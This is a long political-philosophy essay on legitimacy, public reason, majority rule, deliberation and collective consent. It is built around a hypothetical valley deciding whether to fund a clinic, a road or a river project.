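The philosopher Gerald Gaus avoids the asymmetry by treating justice the same way as the good. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, he argues that reasonable people disagree about most political questions too, and that what they share is too thin and abstract to settle many of them. He therefore holds that a law must be justified to each person by that person's own reasons, which may be religious, rather than by shared ones. One resident might support a weekly day of rest because scripture commands it, and another because workers get tired. The law can be legitimate even though neither accepts the other's reason.

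But each person's reasons can also defeat a law. For Gaus, a law fails if someone who had done a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own values would still have more reason to live without it than with it. Several systems of property might pass this test, since almost everyone is better off under any of them than under none. Gaus thinks philosophy cannot show that one of them is uniquely justified, so the choice between them comes from the gradual evolution of social rules.

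Policies that a society could do without are harder to justify. Suppose the clinic would cost each household £200 a year, and one family rejects modern medicine on religious grounds. By their own standards, they would be paying for something worthless or sinful, so the tax fails Gaus's test. Other residents might have similar objections to the road or the river project, and the valley would build nothing. Gaus accepts that many policies on health care and education would probably fail his test.

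Gaus's view treats disagreements about justice and the good consistently, but it favours people who want the state to do less. The religious family can block the clinic even though the parents of a sick child may have stronger reasons to want it than the family has to oppose it. The parents have no such veto over a decision not to have a clinic. Gaus can say that only coercion needs a justification, but the parents could reasonably reply that leaving their child without treatment needs one too. The council could exempt the religious family from the tax, but then others might invent objections to save £200.

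### The valley's three projects

The clinic is easy to defend in neutral terms, because illness interferes with almost any plan of life. So is the road, because people can use income for many purposes. But neutral reasons may not settle the details. If the clinic can offer either fertility treatment or better pain relief, the council must judge how much having children matters compared with being free of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists health care and the treatment of nature among the subjects on which it is unclear whether public reason can give an answer.

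The council could give a perfectionist reason for the river project, that the ceremonies make lives better. It could also give a neutral reason, that the project would provide clean drinking water. Suppose protecting the river would cost £100,000, while a treatment plant would provide equally clean water for £60,000 but leave the ceremonial pools dry. If clean water is the real reason, the council should build the plant, and Group 3 would not get what it wanted even though the council had accepted its neutral argument.

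Religious freedom is a neutral reason that comes closer to group 3's concern. If the new road would pollute the pools, the council should try to move the road, just as it should avoid building through a church. But religious freedom mainly protects the ceremonies from damage. It gives group 3 a weaker claim to money for the musicians, and any group with a similar practice could make the same claim.

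Restating a case in neutral terms can change which alternatives would do just as well and what would count as success. It also favours projects that provide things people can use for almost any purpose. Members of group 3 may reasonably feel that this is unfair, since their custom has to be redescribed before it counts, while health and income count immediately. Neutralists can reply that the same rule applies to secular ideals, so a council could not fund a project just because it thought philosophy was the best way to live.

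Neutral language can also hide a councillor's real motive. A councillor who despises the ceremonies could vote for the clinic and talk only about illness. Rawls's principle requires people to believe sincerely that the reasons they offer are sufficient, but nobody can check this directly. Other residents could ask whether the councillor would change sides if evidence showed that the river project's clean water would prevent more illness than the clinic.

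Neutrality still does not determine which project should win. Each has some public reason in its favour, and people who accept all those reasons can rank the projects differently. Defenders of public reason generally accept this and recommend a fair way of choosing among the acceptable options. A perfectionist council might face the same problem, because Wall's limited principle would require it to be neutral between the clinic and the river if they serve good ways of life that reason cannot rank. Neutralists and perfectionists could therefore both end up calling a vote, and some residents would then have to pay for a project they had opposed.

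## Why should people accept a collective decision they disagree with?

Suppose the road cannot be built and the valley's 300 residents vote between the other two projects. Groups 2 and 3 both prefer the river to the clinic, so the river wins by 200 votes to 100. Lena, who belongs to group 1, has a sick father and thinks the result is a serious mistake. Then the council sends her a tax bill for the river project. Does she have any reason to pay it, apart from wanting to avoid a fine?

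She has heard the arguments for choosing the river and still disagrees. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) argues that a theory of legitimacy has to give someone like her a reason to accept the decision based on how people reached it. He separates outcome-related reasons for using a procedure, which concern its chance of producing a good decision, from process-related reasons, which concern who has a right to take part. As an example of the second kind, a parent on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her own child, even if another passenger would decide better.

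### Acting together

Waldron starts from what he calls the "circumstances of politics". Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics* describes these as two facts about modern societies: people feel a need for a common decision, and they disagree about what it should be. The valley needs a common decision because it has one budget, and if everyone waits for agreement it will get neither project. People have been able to argue about the meaning of *Hamlet* for centuries because they don't have to settle it.

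The residents can't solve this by agreeing to obey the council unless its decision is unjust, because they also disagree about what is unjust. Waldron thinks they need a procedure that does not reopen the dispute. He imagines someone who has lost a vote asking why these people got to decide. In the valley, the answer is that everyone voted. For a national legislature, it is that the members were fairly elected. If she asks why her side's views did not get more weight, the answer is that everyone else could ask for the same. Majority rule gives each person "the greatest say possible compatible with an equal say" for all the others.

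A theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952 supports this. When there are only two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to changes in votes (List 2017, *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*). If the valley had required a two-thirds majority for the river but not for the clinic, the rule would have favoured the clinic before anyone voted.

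In an earlier book, *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron wrote that giving votes equal weight is "a way of respecting persons" (quoted in Eisgruber 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*). Lena can show this respect without changing her mind. She can believe that the valley ought to build the clinic because it is the better project, and also that it ought to protect the river because the majority voted for that. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this a paradox in the theory of democracy. Waldron replies that it is not special to democracy, since anyone with views about both what should be done and who should decide will sometimes find them in conflict.

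### Equal treatment that people can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally, but that people disagree about what this involves and tend to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves. People must therefore be able to see that they are being treated as equals, which a ruler can't ensure just by applying the ruler's own standards. An equal vote meets this requirement because people can see that they have one even while they disagree about everything else. If Lena refuses to pay because she thinks she knows better, she puts her own judgment above her neighbours'.

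Lena could answer that she doesn't think her judgment is better in general, only that she is right about the clinic. But her neighbours are just as sure about the river, and if everyone acted on such confidence, the vote wouldn't settle anything. Christiano's argument also limits what a majority may do. If groups 2 and 3 voted to take away group 1's right to vote, they would destroy the equality that gave their decisions authority, and Lena would have no duty to accept that decision.

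### Why not toss a coin?

Tossing a coin between the clinic and the river would also treat everyone equally. In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Estlund (2000) points out that nobody thinks this is a good way to make laws, so fairness can't be the only thing that gives a law its authority.

Waldron had a reply to a similar objection about a lottery that picks one person's view at random. He argued that majority rule gives each person a greater chance of determining the result. Estlund accepts the mathematics. Suppose there are 101 voters, and each is equally likely to vote either way. One person's vote decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly, and the probability of that is

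C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 people out of 100. In the lottery, each person's chance is 1 in 101, or about 0.01. But Estlund objects that Waldron has not explained why a greater chance of being decisive matters, if everyone's chance is equal anyway. The argument also favours very small assemblies, since the chance rises to 0.375 with five voters, while Waldron prefers large and diverse ones.

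Estlund thinks that large, diverse assemblies appeal to us because people who pool their knowledge and argue with each other are more likely to decide well. His view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, is that a law has authority if it comes from a fair procedure that people can judge, on grounds no reasonable person would reject, to tend to make good decisions. (In later work he calls the views whose objections count "qualified".) Similarly, a jury's verdict can bind people even when it is mistaken, but a verdict reached by tossing a coin would not.

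Estlund argues that we can have reason to think a procedure tends to be right even when people disagree about what is right. Scientists usually can't check a method against an independent list of truths either, so they argue that it would tend to find the truth whatever the truth is. Condorcet's jury theorem is an argument of this kind. Suppose one of two options is correct and each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if each voter's chance is only 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Real voters also influence each other, so their choices are not independent. And if the clinic and the river are on a par, there is no correct answer to find, so Lena's reason to accept the result has to come from fairness alone.

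### Judging procedures by their results

Richard Arneson thinks that theories like Waldron's give procedures too much importance. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that we should choose a system of government by how well it works, as we would choose a tool. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and Arneson denies that anyone has a basic right to such power. On his view, if another system would protect people's rights and well-being better over time, the valley should adopt it, even if it left some residents without a vote.

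Arneson is describing what would justify a system, not what would persuade everyone, so people's disagreement about which results are better does not refute him. Waldron also accepts outcome-related reasons if they don't favour one side in advance. A harder case for Arneson is a choice between two systems that would produce equally good laws, where one system excludes women. He can say that exclusion is itself a bad result if it humiliates women or teaches men to ignore them. But most people would think the women had a complaint even if they didn't mind being excluded.

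Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) goes further than Arneson and defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to have incompetent people make important decisions for them, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. One vote almost never changes a national election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves. Brennan suggests several remedies, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test. In another, everyone votes, answers a quiz about politics and gives details such as age, sex and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks.

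Estlund objects to rule by experts because being right does not make someone the boss. Brennan answers that he claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. This is a fair answer, but someone still has to decide who is incompetent. Estlund later added that educated people may share biases that nobody has yet noticed. In the valley, a test about medicine would favour group 1, and a test about the history of the river would favour group 3.

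Brennan's statistical method corrects for some of these biases, because it does not give more weight to groups whose members do well in the quiz. But it assumes that a better-informed Lena would vote like well-informed people of her age, sex and income. In the American trade-off studies, people's priorities varied much more between individuals than between such groups. Brennan's case is strongest on questions of fact, such as how many patients the clinic would treat. Someone who knows all the facts may still have no better claim than Lena to say how much health matters compared with custom.

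### Disagreement about procedures

Lena may also reject majority rule itself, perhaps because she thinks people whose lives are at stake should have more votes. Christiano raised this problem for Waldron in a passage that Waldron quotes. If people need a higher procedure to settle every disagreement, and they also disagree about procedures, they will need an endless series of them. Waldron answers that Christiano has not shown that the regress does any harm. People have to design some procedure, so they have to think about what makes one fair, even if they disagree about that too.

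This is a good reason to discuss procedures, but it doesn't tell Lena why she should accept the one the valley chose. Estlund argues that Waldron is in deeper trouble, because he seems to accept three claims that can't all be true:

- Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis that nobody could reasonably reject.
- Fair majority procedures make political decisions legitimate.
- People can reasonably reject any view about justice, fairness or legitimacy.

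If the last claim is true, people can reasonably reject majority rule too, and the first claim then implies that no government is legitimate. At a conference, Waldron suggested that perhaps Lena has a duty to obey a law only if it can be justified to her, but the state may enforce it even if it can't. Estlund replies that a state with this permission could have enforced the best law from the start, without holding a vote.

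Estlund would give up the last claim. Everyone already dismisses some objections, such as that a proposal gives too much power to the fairies or that it wouldn't make the objector king. Estlund thinks we must also count some sane and sincere objections as unreasonable, though he admits that this can seem unseemly. If Lena's objection to majority rule is one of them, the council is telling her that it doesn't count, although she is neither crazy nor vicious. Any theory would probably have to do this to someone. The best a theory can do is put as little as possible beyond dispute, and insisting on equal votes puts less beyond dispute than insisting on a view of the good life.

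### People who always lose

Suppose groups 2 and 3 make a pact and vote together on every budget for twenty years. Lena has an equal vote each time, but it never changes the result. She may also have more at stake. List notes that majority rule satisfies the greatest number of people but produces the most total benefit only if everyone has an equal stake. If each member of group 1 would gain 5 points from the clinic and everyone else would gain 1 point from the river, the clinic would produce 500 points in total and the river 200.

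Waldron's defence of majority rule assumes a society in which most people take rights seriously and elections work reasonably well. He also distinguishes between the people who lose a vote and the people whose rights it is about, who may not be the same. Many men voted for women's suffrage, for instance, and some women opposed it. He accepts one limit on majority rule, which Dworkin suggested to him. Passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them to throw overboard, though they could vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or choosing the oldest. But a majority of younger passengers could vote for the age rule, which would condemn the oldest person as surely as a vote by name.

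Christiano thinks that a majority's authority weakens when the same minority always loses, because members of that minority can no longer see that society treats their interests as equally important. That seems right. Lena's reason to accept this year's defeat depends partly on having a real chance of winning in other years.

Courts might protect such minorities. Waldron objects that judges also settle hard cases by voting, and that nine American justices who decide by five votes to four represent nobody. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies that judicial review can be justified even if courts are no better than legislatures at defining rights. He would let either block laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights, so that one can stop a violation the other misses. This helps if the main danger is a harmful law, but Waldron points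 out that a court can also violate rights by striking down a law that protects them. A court's veto would do little for Lena, who complains that the valley has failed to build something.

### Who gets a vote?

Suppose 150 people in the next valley would also use the clinic. If they had voted for it, the clinic would have won by 250 votes to 200. Lena might ask why only people in her valley could vote. Residents can't answer by pointing to an earlier vote about who belongs, because someone had to decide who could take part in that one. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

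One proposal is to give a vote to everyone whom a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can list these voters in advance, because whom a decision affects depends on its outcome. He concluded that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote, which could include almost everyone in the world. Another proposal gives a vote only to people who must obey the decision. This fits Waldron's question better, since people in the next valley won't have to pay the tax and so don't need a reason to accept it. But it would also deny a vote to people downstream whose water the decision would poison.

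Who should get a vote depends partly on why voting matters. If its purpose is to justify a demand for obedience, the people who must obey have the strongest claim to vote. If its purpose is to produce good decisions, as Arneson thinks, a society should include whoever would improve the results. Existing borders may be a sensible starting point because institutions already work within them, but many are the result of wars, and holding a fair vote inside them doesn't make them fair.

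Children must obey laws and live with them for longer than anyone else, yet they usually can't vote. One answer is that they will get their turn later, as every adult did. That is reasonable if they can reverse the decision when they grow up, but not if it has done permanent damage, such as drying up a river. In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. This would give families with children more weight, but parents could use the extra votes for their own interests.

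Future people can't take part in a decision, and the council can't promise them a turn before it becomes final. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to deliberate as if they were living in 2060, and their priorities differed clearly from those of residents who spoke for the present. Both methods make it harder to forget future people, but someone alive today still has to judge what would be good for them. A fair procedure among today's voters therefore can't fully justify a decision to people who come later, and the justification must also show that the decision was reasonably good for them.

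### Is there a popular will?

Lena might also doubt that the vote showed what the valley wanted. The river beat the clinic, but a majority would have chosen the road over the river if the road had still been possible. Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that Arrow's theorem and related results make the idea of a popular will meaningless. He pointed out that when majorities form a cycle, the result depends on who controls the order of the votes. Even without a cycle, different reasonable rules can produce different winners. In the earlier example with five households, a majority preferred the clinic to jobs, but jobs won the Borda count. Riker still valued elections because they let voters remove officials.

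Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986) that voting can be evidence, though imperfect, about which policy is right. Defects in every method of measurement don't show that all measurements are meaningless. They also argued that Riker's argument undermines his own view, because if election results are arbitrary, then so is the removal of an official, and voters can't use elections to punish bad government.

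In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases in which Riker claimed to have found cycles or manipulation, including votes in Congress about slavery, and argued that Riker had misread people's preferences. List reports that Riker's interpretation has become less widely accepted and that several recent studies suggest cycles are rare. But even if cycles are rare, the point about different rules still stands. It seems best to concede that "what the people want" often has no exact meaning until they have chosen a rule. This is a serious problem for politicians who claim that an election gave them a mandate for everything they do. It is much less serious for Waldron, who never said that Lena should obey a popular will. A cycle would still make his procedure less fair, because the person who set the agenda would have a greater say than everyone else.

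### Does deliberation help?

Discussion might make cycles less likely by bringing people's preferences closer to single-peaked. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from nine deliberative polls. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree, and then answer the original questions again.

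The polls asked people to rank three to five options on a total of 13 issues. The researchers found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated

S = m / n

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. In the valley's original dispute, the rankings of any two groups fit on one line but those of all three do not, so S is 2/3. That is the lowest possible value for three options if nobody reports a tie.

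On average, S rose by 0.10. The rise depended on how much attention the issue had received before the poll.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies in Texas, sharing tax revenue in New Haven) | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (broader goals for electricity in Texas) | 3 | +0.116 |
| High (the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, New Haven's airport) | 3 | −0.006 |

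The largest change was on sharing tax revenue between towns around New Haven, where S rose from 0.52 to 0.80. Agreement about the best option, however, increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. S rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among the others. This suggests that learning helped, though people who learn a lot in a weekend may differ from the rest in other ways.

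These results support the hypothesis, but cycles weren't a problem in these polls even before deliberation, because on every issue one option already beat or tied with every other. The more visible change was that a different option won after deliberation on eight of the 13 issues. So discussion may matter less for preventing cycles than for informing people, since an informed majority often wants something else.

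A before-and-after comparison also can't show that the discussion itself caused the change. To test this in the New Haven poll, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, randomly assigned half the groups to discuss the airport first and half to discuss tax revenue first, and questioned everyone again between the two sessions. The formal discussions accounted for much of the poll's effect on one issue but not on the other, and the researchers suggest that discussion has more effect on less prominent issues. Only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed came to the weekend, so the participants may have been unusually willing to listen.

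Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues later developed an index of how well people reason together and found that scores rose in the vast majority of 19 forums (*How Deliberation Happens*, 2024). Activities that built a sense of the group and its norms made the biggest difference. They also found that when an issue was complex, telling participants that their conclusions would directly affect policy could make their reasoning worse, which complicates the case for letting such forums make binding decisions.

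Agreement in a group may not last, either. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, gave 216 people, mostly students, 10 points each to keep or donate to a refugee organisation. The participants first decided alone, then discussed and voted in groups of three, and then decided alone again. In groups of selfish people, the average number of points kept fell from 9.0 to 7.2 in the group vote but rose to 8.6 when they decided alone again. The groups usually reached unanimous decisions even when the rules didn't require it. Unanimity in a meeting may therefore show that people want to get along rather than that they have changed their minds.

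In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment that used a language model as a mediator. Members of small British groups wrote their opinions on divisive questions. The model drafted a statement that the whole group might support, then revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Later work has tried replacing the participants too. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used AI agents built from the survey records of people in a South Korean deliberative poll about finishing two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57% to 59%. In all four sets of agents, a majority opposed finishing the reactors after debating in groups of six, and debate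 did not consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

Even a deliberative poll with real people has limited authority over those who were not there. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that such polls show what the public might want if it were better informed, and that the organisers choose the options in advance. If 130 residents had spent a weekend studying the valley's projects and then chosen the river, Lena would have a good reason to reconsider her view. She would have a reason to pay the tax only if she had also had a fair say in whether their conclusion should count.

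## Does a society need a shared goal?

Lena has to accept defeat only because the valley is choosing one project for everybody. Some political theorists think a society should avoid such choices where it can. In their view, the state can keep order while people pursue their own ideas of a good life. It doesn't need to pursue one itself, so we should not ask whose idea it should pursue.

### Hayek on planning

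The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for a view of this kind in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), an attack on central planning. Someone who plans a whole economy has to decide whether steel should go into hospitals or railways, and so how much each need matters compared with every other. Hayek concluded that planning presupposes a "complete ethical code", which no society has. People in free societies have never had to agree on such a ranking, and nobody, however generous, could know and weigh the needs of millions, because a person can keep only a tiny fraction of other people's needs in mind.

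Hayek thought planning would also damage democracy. People might agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on its purpose, like a group who commit to travelling together before choosing a destination. Voting on the plan clause by clause would not help, because its parts have to fit together. Parliament would therefore hand the planning to experts, who would impose their own ranking of needs on everyone else.

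This is a strong argument against planning everything, but the valley's council only has to compare three projects. Hayek accepted that public authorities must act where markets can't, and his examples included roads, factory smoke and the harm from cutting down forests. He wanted to limit common action to matters people agree on, and observed that they agree most easily on things that serve many purposes. That might strengthen the case for the clinic and the road more than the case for the river, but it doesn't show which to build first.

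He also warned that public spending could grow until it had the same effect as a plan. German authorities controlled 53% of national income in 1928, and he inferred that they indirectly controlled almost all of economic life. That inference seems hasty. Public spending in France is now more than half of GDP, but much of it goes on pensions and benefits, which people spend on their own goals.

### Oakeshott on rules and purposes

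The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished two kinds of association. An enterprise association, such as a university, exists to achieve a purpose (Liberty Fund, 2024). Members of a civil association share only laws, which limit how they may pursue their separate purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* compares these laws to hedges, an image from Thomas Hobbes, because hedges keep travellers on the road without determining where they go. A law against dumping waste in the river is like a hedge, but a law that makes every household spend one day a month restoring the river puts people to work for a purpose they may not share.

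People can usually leave a university if they stop caring about its purpose, but most can't easily leave their state. Oakeshott therefore thought that a state run as an enterprise takes away an important kind of freedom by making people serve purposes others have chosen.

One objection is that every state needs taxes, police and policies. Oakeshott agreed that real states mix both kinds of association, and said he was analysing an idea rather than recommending a constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the goods a civil association needs might include roads, schools and hospitals, and that it can act against epidemics or pollution. On this reading, the council could justify the clinic, the road or a cleaner river. Oakeshott's distinction gives the council a reason not to make the ceremonies the valley's official purpose, but no way to choose between the projects.

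### Nozick's framework

Nozick would let people with different goals live apart. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argues that no single society would be best for all of Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and the reader's own parents. He proposes a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities with their own rules. A central authority would stop communities from attacking each other, settle their disputes and protect the right to leave.

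Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, Nozick doubts that anyone could design it in advance. He thinks it would be better to let people try many kinds of community and abandon the ones they dislike. Some could be illiberal, restricting books or making all their members share their income equally.

The valley's three groups could found three villages, each with its own taxes. Group 3 could then pay for its ceremonies without charging anyone else. This would settle many disputes, but it has several difficulties, most of which Nozick acknowledges.

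Communities affect each other. If oil from one village's road runs into the river, the next village can't use its ceremonial pools, so the villages must decide together how clean the water has to be. Some projects also need many contributors. If a clinic costs £90,000 a year, 300 residents would pay £300 each, but group 1's 100 members would have to pay £900 each to fund it alone.

Leaving is also hard. Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, leave" has less force than "don't join", because someone who has lived in a place for years has friends and other ties there. He suggests that people could sign a contract on joining that entitles them to compensation if the community changes. That would help newcomers with foresight, but not people who were born there and never signed anything. It is also unclear what people may take with them. Villagers might say that a nurse owes the village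 for her training, or that her land belongs to the community, so that she would leave with nothing after thirty years.

Children do not choose their community. Nozick says they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but their parents may have moved there to keep them from learning this. If the central authority insists on teaching them, it relies on a view about what children need, but without that teaching their right to leave may be worth little when they grow up.

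The framework also suits some ways of life better than others. People who think everyone should follow their religion can try to persuade others but not force them, and Nozick accepts that those who want to use force will oppose his framework. A custom that needs everyone in the valley to take part may die out once people can move to a village without it. Nozick replies that a rule with an independent justification isn't unfair just because it affects people differently. That is a good reply, but it commits defenders of the framework to a position on values, because they have to argue that voluntary choice matters more than, for example, keeping a community together.

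### Gray's modus vivendi

John Gray, who thinks value pluralism undermines the usual case for liberalism, would ask for less agreement. According to a Hoover Institution review of his *Two Faces of Liberalism*, he distinguishes two liberal projects. One, which he associates with John Locke and Rawls, is to design a single ideal regime that would be legitimate everywhere. The other, modus vivendi, is to find institutions that let different ways of life coexist peacefully. The terms can differ from place to place, and nobody has to think them ideal. In the valley, group 2 might agree to keep lorries away from the pools if group 3 agreed not to hold ceremonies on the road on market days.

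Rawls objected that a truce lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. If group 2 doubled in size, it might see no reason to keep the lorries away. Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, objects instead that a warrior may prefer going down fighting to living in peace. Hausheer also says that even peaceful groups disagree about what coexistence requires, since what one group considers normal may seem like interference to another. Some residents might think coexistence lets them play loud music near the pools, while others might think it requires silence.

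Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, argues that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi would look more like liberalism than Gray supposes. This seems right, because an agreement that protects weaker groups as well as strong ones will probably need something like individual rights and independent courts. Without them, its terms may just be whatever the strongest group could get.

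### Agreeing on what to do but not why

People can sometimes act together without a shared ranking of values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. He was thinking especially of judges, who have to decide cases despite disagreeing about the nature of justice. Rawls's overlapping consensus covers the basic principles of a whole political system, but Sunstein's kind of agreement can cover a single decision. Everyone in the valley might support a ban on dumping waste in the river, some because they drink the water, some because they fish and some because of the ceremonies.

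Such an agreement doesn't require anyone to call a neighbour's reasons mistaken. But it may break down if someone proposes an option that suits only some of the agreement's supporters, such as the treatment plant that would leave the pools dry. It also can't settle a dispute in which people's reasons lead them to support different projects.

In that case they can bargain. Group 1 might vote for the river this year if group 3 promises to vote for the clinic next year. Both would get what they most want, though group 1 would have to wait, and neither would have to change its view of a good life. But the bargain leaves out group 2, and under majority rule any two groups can make a deal at the expense of the third.

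Suppose the groups, each with 100 members, are bargaining over £90,000. If they start with £30,000 each, groups 1 and 3 can vote to take group 2's share and have £45,000 each. Group 2 can then offer group 3 £50,000 and keep £40,000 for itself. Group 1 can then make group 2 a better offer, and so on. No division is safe, because whenever a group has some of the money, the other two can vote to take it and share it. The result depends on which group makes the last offer before the deadline, or on which is least able to wait. If group 1's members are ill, they may have to accept poor terms.

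Nozick uses similar reasoning to explain why democracies don't redistribute more to the poor. The poorest 49% of voters and the richest 49% each need the middle 2% to form a majority. The rich can always offer the middle slightly more, because the poor would be paying with money taken from the rich and would want to keep some of it. Real voters don't divide so neatly by income, but the example shows why a compromise everyone accepted may still be unfair.

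### Splitting the money

The valley could prevent this kind of bargaining with a rule that divides the budget in proportion to support. With £90,000 and 300 residents, each resident would in effect direct £300. Three groups of 100 would get £30,000 each for their favourite projects. If the groups had 150, 90 and 60 members, they would get £45,000, £27,000 and £18,000.

Dividing the money equally works best when the council can build projects on any scale. Suppose a third of the money would pay for a clinic that opens two days a week instead of six, a third of the road, or protection for a third of the riverbank, and that each would produce a third of the full project's benefits. If we also assume that a point means the same for everyone, we can use the groups' earlier scores to compare an equal split with spending everything on the clinic, which had the highest total.

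| | Everything on the clinic | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Group 3 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Sum | 17 | 15.7 |

Dividing the money lowers the total slightly but leaves no group with nothing. But it can raise the total if the most useful parts of each project come first. For example, if a third of the money produces half of each project's benefits, the groups get 8, 7 and 8.5 points, or 23.5 altogether.

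But if each project needs the full £90,000, splitting the money equally would leave all three unfinished. The council could instead divide the chance of being chosen, by drawing lots with each project's chance in proportion to its support. Before the draw, each group could expect the same average score as in the right-hand column, but afterwards one group would always get nothing, because every project scores 0 with some group. Or the council could divide the time, by building one project a year for three years. That is fairer in the long run, but residents would still disagree about the order, and a sick person may die or a river may dry up before the project that would help is built.

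Proportional division can also miss a good compromise. Suppose a bridge would cost £90,000 and be worth 8 points to every group. If a third of the money produces only a third of a project's benefits, everyone would prefer the bridge to splitting the money equally among the other three projects. But the bridge is every group's second choice, so a rule that divides the money according to first choices would give it nothing.

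### Which options should a society permit at all?

A group that can't agree on the best option may still agree that some options are unacceptable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study this problem, which they call collective consent. Each person ranks the options and reports which of them are acceptable. A rule then determines which ones society consents to, which could be all of them or none, and people choose among the permitted options later. The researchers propose three reasons for refusing consent:

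- Sufficient support: too few people find the option acceptable. The threshold might be half in one setting and 90% in another.
- Minority protection: the option would come at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- Decisively better options: some people find the option unacceptable, while everyone accepts another one.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's idea of a proportional veto, which lets a group block a share of the options roughly in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and

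b / m > 1 − s / n

where m is the number of options, b is the number that every member of the group prefers to the one in question, s is the size of the group and n is the size of the whole population.

Suppose the valley's 300 residents are deciding whether to permit fishing, bathing, boating and dredging for gravel on the river. Group 3's 100 members all rank dredging last and find it unacceptable because it would destroy the pools. The other 200 residents accept it, so it has majority support. But group 3 can block dredging because it prefers the other three of the four options, and 3/4 is more than 1 − 100/300, or about 0.67. It could not block its second-worst option, because it prefers only two of the four options to that one. If the 100 objectors had disagreed about which other activities were better than dredging, they might have been unable to block anything.

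The veto depends on the list of options. Without boating, group 3 would prefer two of the three options to dredging. A veto requires more than 2/3, so dredging would go ahead. If the dredgers instead listed small, medium and large operations separately, group 3 could block only the one it liked least of the six options. This is a serious weakness when the people who want a project also write the list.

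### Combining the three principles

A rule that follows only one of the principles can violate the others. Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets. In one, people had ranked four AI-written answers to each of 319 ethical questions. For 50 of these questions, a majority threshold let through at least one answer that a minority could have blocked with a proportional veto. In surveys about nine real elections, the proportional veto on its own always let through at least one candidate whom fewer than half the voters found acceptable. In the median survey, the least popular candidate it let through was acceptable to only 4% of voters.

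One way to combine support with minority protection is to double everyone's veto power, replacing s / n in the formula with 2s / n. Any majority can then block whatever its members find unacceptable. But small groups become twice as powerful too, so 10% of the population could block about 20% of the options. The researchers prefer to compare the size of the group with the number of people who accept the option, a, instead of with the whole population:

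b / m > 1 − s / a

If a tenth of the population objects and everyone else accepts the option, s / a is 1/9, so the group has only slightly more power than under the original veto. If more than half object, s / a is above 1 and they can always block it. To satisfy the third principle as well, the researchers compare the remaining options in pairs, using a rule under which an option everyone accepts beats any option someone doesn't accept.

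The full combination satisfies all three principles but can be very strict. In data about who should receive a donated kidney, it typically cut a list of 100 possible recipients to about one. That may be useful when there is only one kidney, but it does much more than rule out unacceptable choices. The third principle is also hard to justify when several options can go ahead together. If all 300 residents accept fishing and 299 accept bathing, the valley would have to refuse consent to bathing because of one person, even though allowing bathing would not stop anyone from fishing.

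In the valley's original dispute, the outcome depends on which veto applies. Suppose each group finds its last choice unacceptable, so that 200 residents accept each project and 100 reject it. Under the original proportional veto, no group can block anything, because each prefers only two of the three projects to its last choice. All three projects pass, and the council still has to choose one. Under the revised veto, s / a is 100/200, and 2/3 is more than 1/2, so each group can block its last choice. Every project is one group's last choice, so the council would have permission to build none of them.
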